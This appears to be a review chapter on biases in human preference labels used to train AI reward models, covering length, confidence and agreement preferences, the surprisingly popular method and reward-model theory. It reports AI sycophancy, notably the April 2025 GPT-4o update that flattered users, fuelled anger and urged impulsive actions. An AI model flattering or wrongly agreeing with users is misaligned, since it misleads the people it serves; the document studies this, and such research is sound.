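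Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing raters could reverse majority verdicts on harmfulness, but they used a different filter. They compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that rater's own scores, so a rater could disagree with everyone else and still pass. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the pool voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The more consistent raters also gave higher harm scores, so the filter changed which opinions the labels reflected as well as how noisy they were. They leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

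Consistency checks don't detect raters who consistently apply the wrong criterion, such as interpreting "helpful" as "informative". A rater who always picks the longer answer would make the same choice every time a comparison was repeated, and so would pass the check perfectly.

### What can expose a shared bias

The most direct test for a shared bias is to have raters judge items with known answers. In the two-worlds example, a million unchecked labels cannot show whether raters judge quality or length, but 20 pairs with known answers usually can. A rater who judges quality would get about 18 of them right, and one who judges length would get about 10. If the developer sets the pass mark at 15, the test misclassifies either kind of rater no more than about 2% of the time.

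Test pairs meant to detect a shared bias have to separate quality from the feature suspected of biasing raters. If the better answer were also the longer one in every pair, raters who judged only length would score highly. Simple attention checks can catch raters who aren't reading, but they may miss attentive raters who share a bias.

Known answers can also be used to measure how strongly raters' errors correlate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, checked language-model judges against reference labels. Ten judges built from smaller open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and their majority vote was right only 93% of the time.

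Where no answer is known for certain, experts can relabel a sample. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a project in which more experienced annotators relabelled 210 items, and the regular raters matched them 91% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the regular raters understood the guidelines, but weaker evidence against a bias that came from the guidelines, because the experienced annotators had trained on them too. Experts with time to check facts provide a more independent standard. Comparing raters with them can catch errors like those in the next section's experiment on assertive answers, where raters agreed well but still made mistakes.

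A developer who suspects that a feature biases raters can show them pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. If one answer just adds repetition to the other, raters who consistently choose it are responding to length. Zhao and colleagues tested language-model judges this way, using answers to which GPT-4 had added either emojis and formatting or a fake citation, without changing the meaning. On a ten-point scale, the judges' average score moved by 0.51 points for the emojis and formatting and 0.33 for the citation. These are absolute changes, so they show that the judges were sensitive to style but not which style they preferred. Such tests also find only the biases that someone thought to look for.

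### Asking raters to predict one another

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose getting extra information from raters by asking each one to predict how others will answer, as well as to answer the question. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

When people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. The share who say yes is lower than the average prediction, so the correct answer, "no", is "surprisingly popular", meaning more people choose it than predicted.

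The theory behind the method compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people say yes in the actual world, and 90% would say yes if Philadelphia really were the capital. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share, 60%, is lower than they predict, which shows that "no" is right. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence ratings alone cannot always identify the correct answer, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational respondents.

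Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The method also improved judgments of whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of being right, but a majority vote was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted that shared knowledge once for every vote. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

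The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. There must be many respondents, and they must reason by Bayes' rule, know how people would vote in each possible world, and hold private evidence that is independent given the correct answer. If their combined evidence is misleading, the method can select the wrong answer. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. For instance, people who find the prediction too hard and guess an even split only move the result closer to the majority vote.

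For preference labels, the method could work if a minority noticed a flaw and knew that others would miss it. Suppose 70% of raters choose a padded answer and expect 90% of raters to do the same, while the 30% who notice the padding expect 75% to choose it. The average prediction is 85.5%, so the padded answer gets fewer votes than predicted and the concise answer wins. But if all raters like length and know that others do too, they will predict the vote correctly, and no answer will be surprisingly popular. The method may also help less when the raters are language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found it no better than majority voting for such raters, and suggests that the biases it exploits in people are much weaker in language models.

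## Do human raters share a preference for longer and more confident answers?

In several large collections of human judgements, people choose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. They also tend to prefer confident wording and answers with lists and headings. The best-known study to check one of these preferences against a standard other than the raters' own choices is about confidence.

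### Factual errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone makes people overlook mistakes. Five language models wrote a total of 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. For some outputs, the researchers added an instruction, hidden from raters, to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two other instructions made the language simpler or more complex, and a baseline group had no added instruction.

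Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged them. The first gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The second marked specific errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the third rated how assertive and how complex each output was. Since an instruction about tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers labelled 300 examples themselves and used those labels as the standard. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the two sets of labels gave these rates of factual error:

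| Instruction to the model | Error rate according to crowdworkers | Error rate according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The rate of errors they reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. They also missed more cases in which an assertive answer misrepresented the text it was supposed to summarise or describe.

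Measuring agreement between raters would have done little to reveal this bias. In an earlier experiment on 900 outputs, the same team measured agreement on factual errors at 0.64 on Gwet's AC1. They describe this as good, although it was the lowest figure for any type of error. That experiment did not vary tone, so it doesn't show how well raters agreed about assertive answers.

The earlier experiment also suggests how such mistakes arise. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different request. Raters rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual when its facts were no less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it affect their other judgements. A confident tone could improve that impression.

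Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. This correlation is weaker evidence of bias than the missed errors, because good answers may seem more assertive. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a well-argued answer should be more persuasive.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. If they split the 300 examples evenly among the five conditions, each error rate is based on about 60 outputs, and the contrast between cautious and assertive answers on only about 20 errors. The instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% at baseline. Raters may therefore have missed more errors in assertive answers partly because there was more to check. However, even when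 the model had received no instruction about tone, crowdworkers reported fewer errors in answers that seemed more assertive.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) later looked for the same leaning in a much larger dataset, 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two models. A language model marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the paper compared those marks with people's choices. Its measure amounts to the share of all comparisons in which people chose the answer with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the other one. More confident answers won by 10 percentage points, while answers that admitted more uncertainty lost by 5.

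These margins may reflect a preference for accuracy rather than for confidence itself, because the language model also tended to mark the more confident answer as more factually correct. Confidence is also hard to label. When two of the researchers judged a sample of pairs by hand, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time. The Arena data extend the finding to ordinary votes, but the evidence linking confidence to missed errors still comes from the 2023 experiment.

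### How often the longer answer wins

Length is much easier to measure than confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result that always picking the longer answer matches 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people from many countries. In Findeis and colleagues' Arena sample, the more verbose answer also won by 16 percentage points, roughly 58% to 42%.

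The preference for longer answers is stronger in some other datasets. In MultiPref, where experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs, the more verbose answer won by 30 to 32 points among experts and 37 among non-experts. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising US lawyers compared legal documents written by a language model and chose the longer one about two thirds of the time.

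| Dataset | Raters | Share choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 57% |
| PRISM | Participants in 35 countries | 58% |
| MultiPref | Experts | At least 65% |
| MultiPref | Non-experts | At least 68% |
| JudgmentBench | Practising US lawyers | About 67% |

The MultiPref figures are the margins converted into percentages. They are based on a language model's judgement of which answer is more verbose rather than on a word count.

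Raters also tend to prefer structured formatting. In the Arena sample, answers with more of it won by 17 points, slightly more than verbose ones, and in MultiPref they won by 22 to 26 points among human raters. Arena's operators have responded by adjusting their rankings for style, such as headings, lists and bold text, to estimate how models would compare if their answers looked alike. The adjusted rankings imply that raw votes partly reflect presentation, but they can't show how much of that influence is an error. If a list makes instructions easier to follow, the adjustment removes a real advantage along with any bias.

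In other data, the preference for longer answers is slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%, and concludes that length alone cannot distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Even in Chatbot Arena, voters chose the shorter answer more than four times in ten. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Arena votes in *BiasReducer* to build a test set of "style conflicts" for reward models. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

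### Why these percentages do not measure bias

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so raters can choose them more often without having a length bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and raters pick the better answer 90% of the time regardless of length. They will choose the longer answer in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of pairs, which is about the rate in Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

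A weak correlation doesn't rule out bias either. If the longer answer were better in only 40% of pairs, the same unbiased raters would choose it 42% of the time. Raters who chose it 50% of the time would then be choosing it too often. An analyst can't interpret any of these percentages without knowing how often the longer answer was better.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers in PRISM, where each participant rated up to four models' answers to the same opening message. Comparing these answers removes differences between people and between requests, but longer answers can still contain more information. Participants had first stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, fluency and creativity. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, predicted ratings at least as well as text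 measures designed to capture those qualities.

People may reward features they don't realise they care about, or the text measures may be poor. People who prioritised a quality did not favour answers that scored higher on the text measure for it, but they did favour answers from models that other participants perceived as strong in it. Participants may have recognised informative answers that the text measures missed, and length may have been a partial proxy for that informativeness in the analysis.

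### Experiments that change the length

A stronger test is to change an answer's length and see whether raters change their choice. Yang and colleagues did something close to this with their lawyers. They had instructed a model to write each document at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level, and the higher-level document in a pair was almost always longer. To separate level from length, they kept the excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter before. Twelve lawyers then returned to pairs they had already judged and made 300 new comparisons.

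The excellent document had won 70.3% of the original comparisons. It won only 43.7% of the new ones. To estimate the part played by length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the effects of other differences stay the same. With L for the effect of length and Q for everything else,

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

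Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so length accounts for about 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage over an even split. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 94%. The size of the length difference seemed to matter less than its direction. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level document 64% of the time when the length difference was smallest and 66% when it was largest.

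This is strong evidence that length, or something that comes with it, changes experts' choices. It is weaker evidence that the experts chose wrongly, because the model wrote a new document rather than just padding the old one, and the extra space may have held useful analysis. Yang and colleagues point out that legal work often improves when it covers unusual cases. The labels "excellent" and "good" also describe the instructions the model received, so a lawyer who preferred the new version of a "good" document may have been right.

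Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, kept content more nearly fixed. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. The model then rewrote each answer again without the exaggeration, so that both versions would share any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning the human vote averaged −0.12 across the five features, so the raters leaned slightly against the exaggerated versions.

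This negative average is the best evidence against a general taste for style over substance, but it combines features that people treated very differently. Raters favoured list formatting about as strongly as the study's reward models, which chose it in nearly nine pairs out of ten. The average therefore doesn't show that people dislike long answers. The rewriting also didn't isolate length perfectly. In the paper's example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, which adds information and technical vocabulary.

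Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature stands out more when it is the main difference between two answers. Someone who sees a plain sentence beside a padded version may notice and object to the padding. In ordinary preference data, the two answers usually differ in many ways, and the same person may take the extra words for thoroughness.

### How widely raters share these leanings

Expertise weakens raters' preferences on length and formatting but does not reverse them. MultiPref's experts favoured verbose answers about 6 points less than its non-experts did. When Findeis and colleagues split each group's labels into two sets, the results within each group differed by at most 2 points, so the gap between experts and non-experts is unlikely to be due to chance.

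Instructions can change what raters notice. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. But assertive answers benefited under both sets of instructions. Raters free to use their own criteria gave cautious answers the lowest scores, and raters asked to look for factual errors missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

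Evidence from different countries is more limited. PRISM's participants lived in 35 countries, and Findeis and colleagues found that these participants tended to prefer verbose and confident answers, much as Arena voters did. The average across participants could still hide countries where people prefer short answers. The other studies provide less evidence about differences between countries because they drew on native English speakers, residents of the United States and Britain, US lawyers, or conversations in English.

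Chen and colleagues found that some PRISM participants consistently gave length more weight than others. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when that feedback came from earlier conversations. These differences were hard to use for prediction because most participants had held only about six conversations. Information about the individual improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group's choices improved them by 1.11 points.

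## Do human raters share a preference for answers that agree with the user?

Unlike length or confidence, agreement depends on the user as well as the answer. An answer that calls a career change brave agrees with a user who wants to make it but contradicts one who is having second thoughts. Agreeing is often right, but sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. To detect a preference for sycophancy in rater labels, researchers therefore have to know what the user believes and whether that belief deserves support.

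### The first systematic evidence

The first systematic evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They studied HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference labels that Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers. They drew 15,000 pairs of answers from the part of it concerned with helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice from these comparisons:

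$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The regression estimates the weights α from the raters' choices. It is a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model in which named features make up the difference between the two answers' scores. The prior is that each weight is probably near zero, so the estimates move away from zero only as far as the data support.

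The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on 1,000 held-out comparisons, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. Raters favored truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but when Sharma and colleagues left out part of the data or dropped a feature, authoritativeness was sometimes more predictive, which fits the preference for assertive answers described in the previous section.

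The largest effect of any single feature was about 6 percentage points, "all else equal". Here, this means that one φ is set to 1 and all the others to 0. The model then predicts the choice between two imaginary answers that GPT-4 would rate as equally truthful, equally polite and so on, but one agrees more with the user. A weight of 0.24 raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%. Small weights add up, so an answer that is ahead on four features of that weight would be preferred 72% of the time.

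The regression controls only for the listed features. If GPT-4 misjudged which answer was more truthful, or if agreeable answers were better in some unlisted way, the weight on agreement would reflect part of that difference. The agreement feature is also broad, because GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and a vegetarian who asks for recipes is right to prefer an answer that respects their diet. The reported effect also combines agreement with what users said and agreement with what they implied, which may raise its rank relative to features counted singly. The regression is good evidence that raters in this dataset favoured agreement, but weaker evidence that they favoured it where it was wrong.

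A second experiment tested that more directly, using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that carrots improve night vision. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of answers, choosing between one that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed. The agreeing answers were convincing because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

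These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so a liking for agreement cannot explain their mistakes. Well-written arguments for false claims persuaded them. Sharma and colleagues list pooling more people's preferences among the possible remedies. Under majority voting, this would help when most raters recognize the misconception and do harm when most of them believe it.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

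Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) returned to the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a measure that accounts for whether the user is right. They re-examined HH-RLHF together with Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture differences in values, people from five countries each choose among four answers.

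The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated how well supported each claim was and placed each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating the user's statements. The main measure is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

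| Dataset | Margin | Chose the more agreeable answer | Chose the less agreeable answer | Answers equally agreeable | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this signal weak, but part of the weakness comes from the many ties, which give no evidence of what raters want. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the rate at which Arena voters choose the longer answer. Ties do limit how many labels in a dataset carry the preference, which affects what a reward model can learn from them.

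The margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, they were about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. Raters are right to prefer an answer that accepts a true statement over one that quibbles with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people generally reward flattery, but add that even warranted agreement could teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward.

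An exception is invalid claims about morality or the user's dealings with other people, where Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a wider margin than for valid factual claims. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people leaned slightly the other way. Arena voters favoured the more challenging answer by 3.5 points when the user made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism.

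Language does not explain why Community Alignment differs, since the margin was only 0.7 points among its English examples. Its American raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 14 points when users made contested claims about themselves, although that figure comes from only 267 comparisons.

Sharma and colleagues adjusted for 22 other features of the answers but did not distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that distinction without adjusting for any other features, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was clearer or more complete. No analysis has yet done both on the same labels.

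### Advice about personal problems

Many questions have no answer that a grader could check. Someone who asks how to deal with a difficult colleague, for example, assumes that the colleague is the difficult one. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the term social sycophancy for answers that go too far in protecting the user's self-image, by affirming it or by avoiding anything that might challenge it. They report that preference datasets reward such answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, summarising that result, note that it held in four datasets but the differences were small.

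*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, with most of the requests coming from PRISM. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more hedged, indirect language than rejected ones. They were not detectably more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, or to suggest coping with the situation instead of changing it. A language model, rather than people, labeled the dataset that supplied 99 of the requests.

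Observational data like these cannot show that validation caused the preference. The best causal evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which describes three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on how sycophantic advice affects its readers. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an internet forum, as the person the community had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

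Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones, and less willing to apologise or make amends. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right they thought they had been, which suggests that the reply's verdict influenced people more than its tone.

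This result makes it harder to use considered judgement as a target. An answer that makes readers more certain they are right may also change what they say on reflection, so asking the same people again could fail to expose the error. An outsider's judgement avoids this problem, though the majority view on a forum is not a definitive moral standard. Whether people should rate answers to their own prompts is a question about recruiting raters.

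### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model involved feedback from ordinary users rather than hired raters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

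OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

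Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

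In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has not published how many button presses went into training, but few developers have had access to more human feedback, and it did not prevent the sycophancy. The A/B test could not have protected against it either, because it measured much the same thing as the buttons, whether users liked the answers, in the same population. If 55% of users prefer a new version, 10,000 votes will estimate that share to within about one percentage point, but they will not show whether users prefer it because it is more helpful or more flattering. The testers had less data but better information, because they judged the model against OpenAI's own idea of good behaviour.

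The episode cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the buttons, because OpenAI changed several things together and has not published a version of the model trained with only one of them. OpenAI also presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not say what the primary signal consisted of. If that signal also came from human preference labels, one kind of human feedback had been restraining sycophancy while another encouraged it. A thumbs-up also differs from a preference label because users press the button only when they feel like it and judge a single answer in their own conversation.

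A model's sycophancy does not prove that its raters prefer sycophantic answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three families of small open models through training and scored each stage on three tests of sycophancy. After instruction fine-tuning, but before any preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Even so, in all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, judging by the activity they produced inside the models. Raters' preferences may also have affected the instruction data, since larger models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizeable part of it.

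### How strong and how general the leaning is

Unbiased raters would dislike both agreeing with a user who is wrong and contradicting a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted both mistakes, which makes it possible to calculate how often people chose an answer that made each mistake over one that didn't.

| Dataset | Chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Chose the answer that wrongly challenged |
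|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

In all three datasets, people rejected unwarranted challenges more often than not. They did not reject unwarranted agreement, and in two datasets they chose it slightly more often than the alternative. This asymmetry is better evidence of a shared preference for agreement than the overall margins are, because a preference for accurate answers would push both columns below 50%.

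The figures depend on which language model graded the answers. Gemini 3 Flash marked 42% of individual answers as agreeing inappropriately, while two others marked 31% and 32%, so some of the answers counted as faulty may have been only tactful. The overall margin was positive in every dataset with all three graders, but their marks on individual answers matched only moderately. Random grading errors would pull the percentages in the table towards 50% and make a real preference look smaller, while an error shared by the graders could distort the percentages in either direction.

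Even a 55% preference for the wrong answer makes a majority vote less accurate as raters are added, because the average rater is right less than half the time. The preference must vary across real pairs of answers, though, and on many pairs most people probably notice the fault.

Raters' preference for answers that agree with the user is modest in ordinary preference labels and not universal. It appears among crowdworkers and website visitors, is strongest among Arena voters when users are wrong about moral and personal matters, and is nearly absent in Community Alignment. That dataset differed from the other two in its raters, requests and instructions, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference.

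## What does a reward model learn from biased comparisons?

Most of the shared preferences that researchers have measured in human labels are modest, but with enough labels a reward model will still learn them, because training favours whatever predicts raters' choices. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in reward, and says the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the annotator is using.

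### Why the fit reproduces raters' choices

Take one pair of answers, and let p be the share of the whole rater population that chooses answer A. If the reward model gives A a probability of p̂, its average penalty over a very large number of labels is

$$-p\log\hat p-(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

Shapira and colleagues use this identity in their proofs. The first term, H(p), depends only on how much raters disagree, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the raters' probability and the model's, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Given unlimited labels and enough flexibility to fit every pair, the model with the lowest penalty therefore reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly.

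Now suppose that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but that raters judge each answer by its quality q plus a bonus of b for every unit of its length ℓ. The reward model can match their choices only if the differences between its scores equal the differences in q + bℓ. The learned reward is then

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b\,\ell(y)+c(x)$$

where c(x) is an arbitrary number that depends only on the prompt and that, as Lamparth and colleagues note, comparisons leave undetermined. The length bonus can't hide in c(x), because it differs between two answers to one prompt. More labels bring the estimate of b closer to the raters' actual bonus, not to zero.

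Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. They point out that a model can represent a bias common to all raters, because that bias depends only on the prompt and the answer. It cannot represent how one rater departs from the group average, because that depends on who was judging, and the model never receives that information. To test the effect of a shared bias, they simulated 60 raters whose average preference for answers signed with certain kinds of names was about one point of log-odds. After DPO, the policy used the favoured kind of signature 96% of the time, up from half, though the size of that shift also reflects optimisation pressure.

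### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 in log-odds, so that unbiased raters would choose A 62% of the time. B is 200 words longer, and the raters share a bias that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer for every 100 extra words. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.3, and raters choose A 42.6% of the time.

A developer who collects n labels on this pair can estimate the log-odds from the share of raters who chose A. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96/√(np(1−p)) on either side of the estimate, where p is 0.426. Typical intervals, centred on −0.3, look like this:

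| Labels | 95% interval for the log-odds | Includes 0 (equal quality)? | Includes 0.5 (the true value)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.19 to 0.59 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | −0.70 to 0.10 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | −0.34 to −0.26 | No | No |

With 20 labels, the developer knows very little, but the interval contains the true value. With 100, the interval excludes the true value but still leaves open which answer is better. With 10,000, the developer can be almost certain that raters prefer B, but would be wrong to conclude that B is better. Those 10,000 labels estimate how often unbiased raters would choose A with about the same expected squared error as six labels from unbiased raters.

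This doesn't require thousands of labels on any one pair, because a reward model can learn the same bias from many different pairs and apply it to new ones. At 0.4 per 100 words, 125 words of padding cancel A's advantage in quality.

Survey statisticians know a similar problem. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

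$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. Without random sampling, even a small correlation greatly increases the estimate's error. Meng estimates from a survey of the 2016 US presidential election that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400.

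An analyst who ignored the problem would calculate a very narrow confidence interval from the 2.3 million people, centred on the wrong value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a statistics blog post, attributes the paradox to error bars that cover only sampling error when they should cover total error.

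Meng's formula concerns who ends up in a sample, and it assumes the recorded answers can be trusted. A shared rater bias is a fault in the answers themselves, which Meng calls a much harder problem. Sampling the whole population removes selection error, since f is then 1, but it would not remove a shared bias. If every possible rater judged the pair above, the result would still be 42.6%.

### When a biased preference becomes a higher average score

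Real prompts have many possible answers, and raters' bias may be strong on some pairs and weak on others. Shapira and colleagues ask when such a mixture leads a reward model to give one kind of answer higher scores on average. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Only a comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, which they call a mixed pair, bears directly on the gap between the groups. Their mixed-pair bias statistic, for the Bradley-Terry model, is

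$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_0)}{1-P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_0)}\right]$$

where y₁ is an agreeing answer and y₀ a correcting one, each drawn at random from the answers of that kind that the starting model gives. In words, B is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins.

Theorem 4 in their paper states that if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the fully trained reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when B is positive. The proof gives the stronger result that the average gap in scores equals B. This follows from the convergence argument, because each log-odds in the average is the difference between two learned scores. The sign of B matters because weak optimisation pressure moves the policy towards the group of answers with the higher average score.

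Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when B is negative. Suppose they beat correcting answers 60% of the time in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, the agreeing answer endorses something dangerous, such as doubling a drug dose, and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. A 60% chance is a log-odds of 0.41, while a 1% chance is −4.60, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward model will give agreeing answers a slightly lower average score than correcting ones, even though the agreeing answer scores higher in most cases.

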